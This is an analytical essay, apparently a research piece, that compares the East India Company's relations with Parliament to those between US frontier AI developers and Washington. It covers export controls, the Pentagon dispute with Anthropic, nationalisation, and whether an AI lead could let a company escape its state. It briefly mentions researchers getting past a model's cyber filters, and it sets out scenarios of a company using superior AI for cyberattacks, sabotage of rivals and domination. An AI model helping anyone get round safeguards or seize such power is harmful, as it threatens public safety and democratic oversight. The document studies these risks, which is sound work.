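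War and scandal led to the next Act. In 1782 the House of Commons called on the directors to remove Hastings over the treatment of the raja of Benares. The directors agreed in August but changed their minds in October because he was doing well in a war against the Marathas. Pitt's India Act of 1784 then placed six government commissioners over the directors and banned wars of conquest. The politician Edmund Burke led the prosecution of Hastings before the House of Lords from 1788. The trial lasted seven years and ended in acquittal, but it made the Company's rule in India a matter for Parliament.

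The ban on conquest had little effect. Ministers sent Richard Wellesley out as governor-general in 1798, and he defeated Mysore within two years and attacked the Marathas in 1803. The Company's debts grew from 120 percent of its yearly revenue in 1793 to over 300 percent in 1809. When its charter came up for renewal in 1813, the Company again needed the government's help, and merchants in other British ports wanted a share of its trade. Parliament ended its monopoly in India but let it keep the tea trade and trade with China, and declared the Crown sovereign over its territories. According to Basildon Heritage, the Company's ships still dominated eastern markets afterwards.

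The Act of 1833 ended the East India Company's trade and left it as an administrator of territory. Free traders were strong in Parliament, which had been reformed the year before, and they had no wish to renew the Company's China monopoly. Shareholders gave up the Company's commercial assets for a guaranteed dividend of 10.5 percent a year, which Indian taxpayers would fund. The directors had defended the Company's powers fiercely in 1773, but sixty years later its owners accepted an annuity in place of a business. This change bears on whether survival was really one of the Company's aims.

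In 1857 much of the Company's Bengal Army rebelled, and Indian rulers and thousands of civilians joined in. The British suppressed the rebellion brutally, and hundreds of thousands of people died in the fighting and in the hunger and disease that followed. Parliament blamed the Company's government and in 1858 transferred India and the Company's armies to the Crown. The Company existed until 1874, mainly to pay the dividend.

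The Company never used its army against the British state. Its officers were British, and most planned to retire to Britain with their savings. If the directors had moved against Parliament, they would have lost their property and probably their lives. Parliament also had a good deal to lose, so it was slow to act against the Company. According to the National Army Museum, customs duties on the Company's imports at one time brought in a tenth of the government's revenue.

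### Sovereign, delegate or hybrid

Scholars disagree about where the Company's authority came from. Stern (2011) argues in *The Company-State* that it was a political body and a corporate sovereign well before Plassey, not a trading firm that acquired governing powers by accident. Stern describes a world of overlapping sovereignties, where a corporation could hold some powers of government while its members remained a king's subjects. In the 1680s the directors held that the authority of Crown and Parliament stopped at the borders of England and Wales, and they told their staff to obtain Mughal grants in the Company's name, not the nation's. Raianu (2025) summarises Stern as arguing that this overlapping sovereignty faded only in the early nineteenth century, when a centralising state began to take control of the empire.

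Andrew Phillips and Jason Sharman put more weight on delegation in *Outsourcing Empire* (2020). According to Blumlo's *Review of Outsourcing Empire*, they describe company-states as hybrids that rulers created before people separated the public sphere from the private one. A ruler lent a corporation the right to fight and negotiate in order to pursue distant trade and conquest without paying for it or managing it. That account explains well why governments ended the arrangement once they could run empires themselves. An English court took a similar view in 1684, when the Company sued Thomas Sandys for trading without its licence. The Company won, but the court traced its monopoly to the king's power over trade, war and peace.

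After studying the records of 16,740 meetings of directors and shareholders between 1678 and 1795, Srivastava concluded that the Company's directors first treated their powers as a privilege from the Crown and later as a right of their own. Conquering Bengal had given them something that no English charter had granted, and repeated peace talks forced them to spell out what they claimed. In a petition of 1698 they defended their "rights, privileges, and inheritances", but in 1773 they spoke only of rights. The change in wording was not clear-cut, though, because a petition against a bill of 1783 mentioned privileges again. Another of Srivastava's works, *Hybrid Sovereign Empire in the English East India Company* (2022), treats the mixture of public and private as the key to the Company's success. The Company had both formal ties to the state, such as negotiations over the charter, and informal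 ones.

Whether the Company was a pole depends less on who was right about its legal authority than on whether London could make it obey. Before 1773 Parliament had hardly tried. After 1784 Parliament usually succeeded eventually, but a governor-general could still conquer a kingdom before anyone in London objected.

### The Company and present-day firms

The Company's history shows that a pole need not be a state, at least in a regional system. It remained a company throughout, yet its neighbours armed and allied against it much as they did against one another. Its history is much weaker evidence that a company could become a pole through technology. The Company had nearly everything on Waltz's list of capabilities, including the territory and population that an AI developer lacks, and it acquired most of it by conquest.

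The English East India Company grew up as the Mughal Empire broke apart, thousands of miles from its home government. The leading AI developers operate under a working government that can reach them within minutes and has legal powers no eighteenth-century minister had. Few people in 1700 thought it strange for merchants to own warships. By 1833, as Stern recounts, the historian and politician Thomas Macaulay found it "strange, very strange" that a society of traders governed an empire, even while defending the Company's role in India. A company that raised an army today would alarm its home state long before it had 18,000 soldiers.

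An AI developer could, though, be in a stronger position than the Company was in one respect, because frontier developers already build systems that their own government cannot build for itself. The Company never had a weapon that the British state lacked. Its soldiers carried much the same muskets as the king's, and the Royal Navy could have cut it off from India at any time.

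## How home states control companies

A government can have much more power to shut down a firm's operations than to make the firm do what it wants. The Royal Navy, for example, could have ended the East India Company's trade within a year or two by cutting it off from India. But the navy could not have collected the taxes of Bengal, because the British government needed the Company's own officials for that.

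American airlines are a modern example. Within hours of the attacks on 11 September 2001, the US government grounded all civilian flights in the country. In August 2021 it called up eighteen airliners from six airlines for the evacuation of Afghanistan. The airlines had promised the planes in return for regular military business.

Realists tend to count every company's strength as part of its home state's power. Much of the evidence for this shows states stopping companies from doing something, as when China refused to let an American buyer have TikTok. Two disputes between Anthropic and the US government in 2026 are a better test, because officials tried both to stop the company from doing some things and to make it do others.

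### Export licensing

The US Commerce Department can require a company to get a licence before it sends certain technology abroad. It can also impose this requirement on a single company through a private "is informed" letter. These controls work only if a law covers the technology and the company has enough staff and property in the United States for the penalties to deter it.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong filters against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer filters and was open only to a small group of trusted partners, for finding and repairing software weaknesses. Researchers at Amazon then found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past some of its filters, and the government learned of their report.

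On the afternoon of 12 June, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told Anthropic by letter that it now needed a licence before any foreign national could use either model, whether abroad or in the United States. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening.

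In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of the danger. The company argued that no developer could release new models if every flaw this narrow led to a recall, but it complied with the directive.

The legal basis for the order was weak. Lutnick cited a power to put interim controls on emerging technologies and a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, yet he restricted foreigners of every nationality. The Commerce Department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), and Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access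 to Fable an Export?* explains that someone who types a question and reads the answer never receives the model. The department could reply that a foreign laboratory can train its own model on large numbers of such answers (distillation). According to the essay, existing rules probably do not support this argument.

Anthropic chose to negotiate, and the Miami Herald reported that its senior technical staff were meeting Commerce officials by 15 June. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. On 26 June Lutnick let organisations on an approved list use Mythos 5 again. He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

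Anthropic had by then trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but interrupted harmless programming work more often. It also promised to give the government early access to important new models and their safeguards, report serious misuse quickly, set aside staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a common industry standard. Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, describes similar commitments as conditions for lifting the controls.

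It is unclear how much of this was new, because Anthropic had been working with the government on testing models before release for nearly two years. It is also unclear whether the danger justified the order. The company says its own tests showed that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same software flaws, but those results come only from the company. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

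The order shows that a government may be able to stop a leading AI model with only one cabinet secretary, one letter and a legal theory that many lawyers doubted. It probably also made developers more willing to agree to later requests. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reports that ten days before the letter, Trump had signed an executive order letting developers volunteer their models for government vetting. According to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026), the government had asked OpenAI by the end of June to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. OpenAI began with a small group of them.

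A company that expects such an order can build nationality checks in advance, so that it loses only its foreign users. It could also publish a model for anyone to download. The government could not then recall the model, but the company would have given away its product and might be prosecuted if it published after the order came.

### Exclusion from government contracts

A government can stop buying from a company without any special power, though it needs another supplier. To make the company lose more revenue than the government's own purchases provided, it also needs a law that covers the company's business with others.

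*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, is the fullest account of the second dispute. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

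That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

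On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and gave him until 5 pm on 27 February to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would label it a supply chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

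Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the label. He also barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even activity unrelated to defence.

Hegseth used two laws, which sent the dispute to two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not fit the first law's definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns sabotage by an adversary. Her evidence included a 4 March email in which Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had just described Anthropic as hostile in a memo, told Amodei that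 "we are very close here" on a contract. Lin blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but said that the Pentagon was free to choose its own AI supplier.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, thought Lin gave too little weight to the military's side. He argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that armed forces cannot plan around a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of its technology. Two of the three judges in the other case found a similar concern reasonable.

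That case, in the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit), concerned a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. In April the court refused to suspend the label while it considered the case. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military supplies during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the label two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down during an operation, Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim that Lin had accepted. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the May hearing she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular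 overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Pentagon "virtually unchecked power" over contractors that have shown no bad motive (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending in late November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work on them, but it can't forbid those contractors to use Claude for other work.

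### Whether the Pentagon got the uses it wanted

Anthropic still has not agreed to either of the uses the Pentagon wanted, although it says the label has cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

The Pentagon did have working copies of Claude, though. Once Anthropic delivers a model to military systems, it cannot see what users type, change the model or shut it down. Michael had warned that the company might disable Claude in the middle of a war, but the government largely abandoned that claim in court. The two prohibitions were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing, so the Pentagon could have broken the contract and tried the forbidden uses.

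A government that takes a model against the company's will would still have trouble using it. Developers train their models to decline some tasks, and changing that takes skill. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests, and the agency needed Anthropic's help to fix the problem. The government's copy also wouldn't improve. Each new version is a separate model that the company has to train and hand over, so the copy would fall behind within months.

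The Pentagon also had other suppliers. Hegseth told Amodei that these suppliers had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon on the day of the break. The agreement apparently included safeguards, which Amodei dismissed to his staff as "safety theater". The public record does not show whether any developer has supplied AI for the two uses Anthropic refused.

### Why pressure worked in June but not in February

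A government that can stop a company can use the threat to direct it. Suppose the company loses s if a measure takes effect and lasts, and the probability of that is p. If obeying would cost the company c, it should give in when

p × s > c

If a measure would cost a company $4 billion and there is a 50% chance that the courts will strike it down, the company should accept any demand that costs less than $2 billion.

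In June, Anthropic stood to lose worldwide sales of its newest models, and the loss began at once. Obeying required only an irritating filter and some staff and computing time. In February, the Pentagon contract was worth at most $100 million a year, although the threat to Anthropic's business with contractors was much larger. Anthropic thought obeying would do it enormous harm, writing that dropping the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". Two cases can't prove the formula, and the company may have refused on principle without calculating anything. But the formula explains why the D.C. Circuit's ruling matters to other firms, because the ruling raises p.

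The government also has a reason not to ruin a company whose next model its officials want. By April, while the label was in force, the National Security Agency had reportedly begun using an earlier version of Mythos.

Threats also work best when officials can check compliance. Officials can test whether a filter blocks a prompt and see whether a model arrived before its release date, but they can't easily tell whether a team of researchers is doing its best or merely adequate work.

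### Compelled production

The Defense Production Act, passed during the Korean War in 1950, lets the president require companies to put government orders ahead of other orders. Wilful refusal can bring a fine or up to a year in prison. In March 2020 Trump used the Act to order General Motors to make ventilators, which it was already preparing to do. By the end of August the company and its partner had delivered 30,000.

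Ventilators suited the Act well because officials could count and test them. It is less clear that the Act could compel a developer to supply a model on terms it has always refused. The regulations let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that it had never sold Claude to the military without the two prohibitions. The government could have answered that the model was the same and only the contract terms differed. Hegseth never used the Act, so no court had to decide the question.

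Even if the government won, it would still depend on the company's engineers. The US constitution forbids forced labour, so they could resign. Those who stayed could do exactly what they were told and nothing more.

### Sites, electricity and chips

Anthropic rents most of its computing power from larger companies such as Amazon and Google. The US government could therefore cut off that supply by ordering a few companies to stop serving Anthropic. It would need a law that allows this and suppliers that value their relations with Washington more than one customer. Suppliers have good reason to put Washington first, since they need permits, export licences and federal contracts.

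A developer can protect itself by owning its data centres, spreading them across several countries and generating its own electricity. Elon Musk's company xAI brought gas turbines to its site in Memphis because it wanted power sooner than the grid could supply it. Turbines can keep a site running if the electricity company cuts it off, but they need a gas pipeline, which a government can also close.

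Chips give the government a slower kind of control. If it stopped new deliveries, a developer could run its existing models for years but would fall behind in training new ones. Google designs its own AI chips but depends on factories in Taiwan to make them, and Washington has already restricted what those factories can make for Huawei.

All of these measures stop a company. The government could run the machines itself after seizing them, but it would need the models and people who know how to operate them.

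### Pressure on leaders

A government can also influence a company's leaders through investigations, public attacks or promises of favour. In August 2025 Trump demanded the resignation of Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan. Two weeks later Tan still had his job and the government had agreed to take a stake of about 10% in the company. China has gone further. After the businessman Jack Ma criticised financial regulators in October 2020, the regulators halted the share offering of his company Ant, and Ma disappeared from public view for nearly three months.

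Events at Nvidia in November 2026 are harder to interpret. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, resigned after reports about his personal conduct, including a relationship with someone suspected of links to Chinese intelligence. Huang disputes that the person worked for China. The board reinstated him on 23 November, less than two weeks after he resigned, saying that his return posed no national security risk and citing input from the US government. Trump claimed credit, NPR reported in *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026). At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang apologised for falling short of company standards. The board evidently wanted the government's approval, or at least wanted to be able to cite it. This is far from showing that Washington chose the chief executive, and a president's claim of credit is weak evidence that it did. The affair may equally show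 how much the government wanted an experienced leader at a company it relies on.

Replacing a company's leader doesn't necessarily change what its staff will do. When OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and the directors gave in. A government that installed its own choice of leader at a frontier developer might face the same reaction, though perhaps not if the staff thought the country was in danger.

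### Takeover and the case for nationalisation

A government that owned a developer could appoint its managers, open its records and set its goals. To take ownership, it would need legal authority, money and employees willing to stay.

A US president probably can't seize a company without Congress's approval. In April 1952 Harry Truman seized most American steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. In June the Supreme Court ruled, six to three, that he had no authority to do so. Takeovers have gone more smoothly when Congress has agreed. The government ran the railways under a wartime law from the end of 1917 until 1920 and then returned them to their owners.

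The constitution also requires fair compensation. Anthropic reportedly sought a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion in its share offering. Buying the company at that price would cost about as much as Congress allocates in a year to all discretionary programmes, including defence. Smaller stakes are much cheaper but bring less control. The government required a single "golden share" in US Steel as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company in 2025. The rights the share gives the president are mostly vetoes over decisions such as closing plants or moving the headquarters.

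Supporters of nationalisation first cite security. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that no start-up could protect superintelligent AI from foreign spies or be trusted to command it, and he predicted that the US government would take charge of a national project. Supporters also argue that if AI decides wars, voters should be able to remove the people who control it, and they can't vote out a board of directors. A single public project could also slow down for safety without a domestic rival overtaking it.

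The main argument against nationalisation is that it would concentrate power in the executive. Anthropic's refusal of mass surveillance had practical consequences because the company was separate from the government. A public laboratory's director could refuse too, but the president could replace the director. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson made this concern central to *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (2024), and tentatively concluded that merging Western AGI projects would be a mistake. They also doubted that a merger would reduce racing, since it might provoke China to speed up. Opponents can add that many of the best researchers might leave for other employers, and that a merger would disrupt work for months, a significant delay in this field.

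While several developers are closely matched, the case against public control seems stronger for many purposes, because the government can buy most of what it wants and turn to another supplier when one refuses. If one company pulled far ahead, competition would no longer restrain it and public control would be more valuable, but that company would also be the hardest to take over.

### Force

Police or soldiers could occupy the headquarters of any American AI developer in an afternoon, and no developer has the means to resist them physically. The government would need forces that would obey a possibly unlawful order. It would also need to know where the important machines are and be willing to frighten every other investor in the country.

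A developer's best protection against force is that its most valuable assets, its models, are files that are easy to hide or destroy. Staff could encrypt them, delete them or keep copies abroad, although anyone who did so would risk prison. Soldiers who captured a data centre might then find nothing usable on its disks.

Governments have occasionally succeeded in forcing skilled people to work. In October 1946 the Soviet Union took more than 2,000 German specialists to its territory, many of them at gunpoint. The rocket engineers among them helped reproduce Germany's wartime V-2 missile. Soviet managers increasingly kept them away from the newest designs and sent them home in the 1950s. Coercion gave the Soviet programme existing knowledge, but the programme relied on its own engineers for later work. A government that seized a frontier developer might not have such engineers.

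### Which power absorption requires

A home state absorbs a company's power only if it can direct the company, because the company's capabilities add to the state's strength only if the state can use them. A model that nobody can run, for example, adds nothing. If the state can shut the company down, it can overrule the company, so the company can't be a pole. A company that a state can stop but not direct is therefore neither a pole nor fully part of one. The claim that firms are always absorbed overlooks this possibility.

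A realist could object that this sets the standard too high. The American government doesn't direct Ford from day to day, but Ford's factories still count as American strength because the state could redirect them in a war. But in June 1940, before the United States entered the war, Henry Ford refused to build Merlin aircraft engines for Britain. The government didn't force him and turned instead to another carmaker, Packard, which built more than 50,000. After the United States entered the war, Ford's company built thousands of bombers.

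The standard should therefore be whether a state could direct the capability in an emergency, through one firm or another. By that standard, Washington controls most of the American AI industry. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have AI capabilities within months of one another, so if one refused, the government could turn to another with little loss. Anthropic accepted most military uses and refused two, and in a major war its staff might well change their minds, as Ford did.

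Anthropic's freedom to refuse also came from the American state. It had no means of resisting Hegseth except American courts and the constitution, and Judge Lin's order protects it only as long as other officials obey her. Unlike the East India Company's governors in India, who could defy London because letters took months to arrive, Anthropic could defy the Pentagon because another part of the same government allowed it to and because the Pentagon could do without Claude. If no other developer could supply a close substitute, officials would have much more reason to make the company comply and much more to lose by shutting it down.

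## How an AI lead could make a company independent of its state

When Anthropic refuses a request, the US government can turn to OpenAI or Google because their models are nearly as good. If one developer's AI became far better than everyone else's, the government would have to accept that company's terms or do without the best AI. In the extreme case, the government might be unable to resist the company.

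The philosopher Nick Bostrom described that extreme case in *Superintelligence* (2014). He wrote that an actor has a decisive strategic advantage if its technology and other strengths would let it achieve "complete world domination". Decisive capability means nearly the same thing, but explicitly counts the holder's own government among those unable to resist. An actor could have either without using it.

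Bostrom's readers soon noticed that a country might have such an advantage even if the people who built the technology did not. In an online reading group on his chapter, one participant suggested that the United States could have dominated the world when only it had atomic bombs. KatjaGrace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, found this plausible but thought any small group involved would have struggled to do the same. The scientists at Los Alamos knew how to design a bomb, but the government owned the reactors that made the plutonium and the aircraft that carried the weapon.

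Cotra gives the fullest argument that an AI company could escape this limit. The company starts with a lead of a few months. AI then speeds up AI research so much that the same gap in time becomes a far larger gap in capability. The company uses its better AI to gain the ability to attack networks, make money or build weapons. Finally, its government either comes to rely on the company for protection or can't defend itself against the company.

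The conclusion depends on all four steps happening. If each had a 50 percent chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all four would be about 6 percent. At 80 percent each, it would be about 41 percent. People who disagree moderately about the steps can therefore disagree a great deal about the conclusion.

### What a lead of three months is worth

Suppose that capability doubles every d months and that a follower takes the same path as the leader, L months later. The leader's capability is then a fixed multiple of the follower's:

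ratio = 2^(L/d)

The three leading American developers are within a few months of one another, so three months is a reasonable value for L. The best-known estimate of d comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the length of the tasks AI can complete, most in software, doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a three-month lead equals 0.83 doublings (3 ÷ 3.6), which gives a ratio of 1.8. If the doubling time fell to one month, the same lead would equal three doublings, which gives a ratio of 8.

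| Lead | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 1.8 months | Every 1.2 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 3 months | 1.8 | 3.2 | 5.7 | 8 |
| 6 months | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | 64 |

Halving the doubling time helps the leader exactly as much as doubling its lead, but it also makes catching up more worthwhile for rivals. With a one-month doubling time, a rival that cuts the gap from three months to one reduces the ratio between them from 8 to 2.

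A faster pace does not make the lead any longer in time. The follower still reaches the leader's present level in three months, and if the leader's progress levels off, the follower catches up three months later. The leader therefore has about three months to use a new ability before somebody else has it too, which is plenty of time to break into a computer network but very little to build a factory.

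The formula also assumes that the follower's progress doesn't depend on the leader. A leader that bought most of the world's AI chips would slow its rivals and lengthen L, while a rival that copied the leader's methods would shorten it.

The 3.6-month doubling time seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, which would keep the ratio for a three-month lead between 1.7 and 1.9. The task lengths for particular models were much less certain.

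### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

A ratio of 1.8 would hardly worry a government, so Cotra's argument depends on the doubling time falling. The best evidence that it might is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

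Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers. A model's capability depends on how much computing power goes into training it and how efficiently the algorithms use that power. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast for the overall pace to double.

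Better algorithms in turn require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If these two inputs matter equally and only the researchers' work increases, doubling the pace takes four times as much work, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Researchers also use up the easiest ideas first, so keeping up the faster pace for several months takes still more. Cotra roughly estimates the total at ten times as much work, as if each researcher did ten days' work every day. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about twelve times.

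Such a large gain in research labour might compound, with better AI doing more research and producing still better AI. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, thought METR's findings strongly supported the idea that better AI supplies much more research labour (*Updates from METR report*, 2026). He was less sure that extra labour would keep helping if the supply of chips for experiments stayed fixed. A laboratory with a thousand good ideas and enough chips to test ten of them gains little from another thousand. Davidson judged that a runaway acceleration "could go either way".

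Even without a runaway, Davidson expects AI progress to become two to three times as fast once AI automates the research. If task lengths grew faster by the same factor, their doubling time would fall from 3.6 months to between 1.2 and 1.8 months, and a three-month lead would give a ratio of 3.2 to 5.7. The 3.6-month figure may already include part of that speed-up, which would make these ratios too high.

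Lifland and colleagues now all expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck to prevent further acceleration. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, the loop Davidson examined.) This step in Cotra's argument looks stronger than when she published it in June. But the new evidence concerns only one company, and if OpenAI and Google are speeding up similarly, Anthropic's acceleration hasn't lengthened its lead, measured in time.

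### Why task length is not power

METR's measure is the 50 percent time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines this as the time people typically take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50 percent success rate. A model with an 18-hour horizon can do longer tasks than one with a 10-hour horizon, but this doesn't make it 1.8 times as powerful.

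Suppose breaking into a ministry's network would take a skilled person 15 hours. The 18-hour model will probably succeed and the 10-hour model will probably fail, so a modest lead makes a large difference. If the job would take one hour, both models will usually succeed, and if it would take a month, both will usually fail. The value of a lead therefore depends on whether an important task is too long for one model but not for the other.

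Multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always raise difficulty by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute ones was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more broadly that tests can rank models but can't measure how many times better one is than another. A ratio of 8 might therefore correspond to a small practical advantage or an overwhelming one.

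The tasks that METR can score also differ from most of what a company would have to do to hold off a government. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the measured acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can easily train a model to do better. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. Bargaining with a president or judging whether generals will obey orders is even harder to score than designing a test.

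Even inside AI companies, models seem to manage much shorter tasks than METR's chart implies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates extrapolated from METR's data with OpenAI's and Google's figures for their own research work, all at an 80 percent success rate. The extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The reported speed-up at Anthropic could still be real, since AI can save researchers a lot of time by doing many short tasks. But the gap suggests that the chart shouldn't be used to judge a company's strength.

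Task length also doesn't measure how many copies of a model a company can run. A company with a slightly worse model but ten times as many chips can run ten times as many copies, which may matter more than the difference in quality when defending thousands of computer systems at once.

### Turning better AI into strength

Cyberattacks are the quickest way to turn an AI lead into power because they need no factories. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape". Cotra worries that if one company's AI, such as Claude, became good enough, neither ordinary institutions nor any other AI could defend against it, and people would have to rely on that same AI for protection.

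Defenders have some advantages that do not depend on having the best model. They can disconnect their most important systems from the internet, and they can search their own code for flaws, while an attacker may never see that code. Cyberattacks also tend to do mostly temporary damage. In 2022, for example, Starlink replaced Ukraine's hacked satellite network within days. A company could still cause enormous harm with cyberattacks, and might deter a government from moving against it, but it would find controlling a country much harder than disrupting one.

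Economic strength would last longer. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which Davidson wrote, examines whether an AI leader could come to dominate the world without attacking anyone. In the past century, rich economies have tended to grow at fairly steady rates, so an economy twice as large as another stays about twice as large if both grow at the same rate. If AI and robots did most of the work, output could buy more workers, which would make more output, and growth would get faster as the economy got larger. Forethought uses this formula for an economy that starts at size Y₀:

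Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t)

Suppose k is 0.1, country A starts at 2 and country B starts at 1. After four years, A has reached 2 ÷ 0.2, or 10, and B has reached 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7. A has gone from twice B's size to six times B's size. In the fifth year A becomes infinitely large under the formula, so the formula can describe only growth before some physical limit.

Trade changes the result, because the countries left behind can trade with one another and grow as a single bloc. A country would therefore need more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. Davidson thinks the United States might reach that share from its present 25 percent or so, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. Even then, other countries would keep copying its technology unless it made a large, well-coordinated effort to stop them.

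A company starts much further behind. Nvidia produces about 0.2 percent of the world's yearly output, so an eightfold rise would bring its share to less than 2 percent. Davidson's scenario for a company instead begins with a monopoly on the best AI, which the company might keep by buying most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for favourable rules or sabotaging its rivals. Before the monopoly ends, the company has to acquire more machines, buildings and other physical capital than the rest of the world combined.

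The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of physical capital. If the company acquired $1 trillion and kept its monopoly for another nine months, its capital would have to double every month to overtake the rest of the world, reaching $512 trillion. With a lead of three months, it would have to double about every ten days. Davidson had estimated that physical capital would double about once a year after AI matched human abilities. At that rate, $1 trillion would grow to only $1.7 trillion in nine months. He later added that AI might be much more capable by this stage than he had assumed, which would make faster growth more plausible, but he still thought it unlikely overall that a company could outgrow the world.

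AI developers' budgets have grown a good deal since Bostrom's book came out. In the 2014 reading group, the AI researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that a team with a $1 billion budget could become a thousand times more productive and still be smaller than the world's armed forces. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's costs were about $70 billion a year. A thousandfold increase would bring that to $70 trillion, more than half of world output.

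A company would need enough strength to hold off its own government to become independent, and would also have to rank with the great powers to count as a pole. It could do either without outgrowing the rest of the world. A smaller amount of the right kind of capital, such as drone factories, might be enough.

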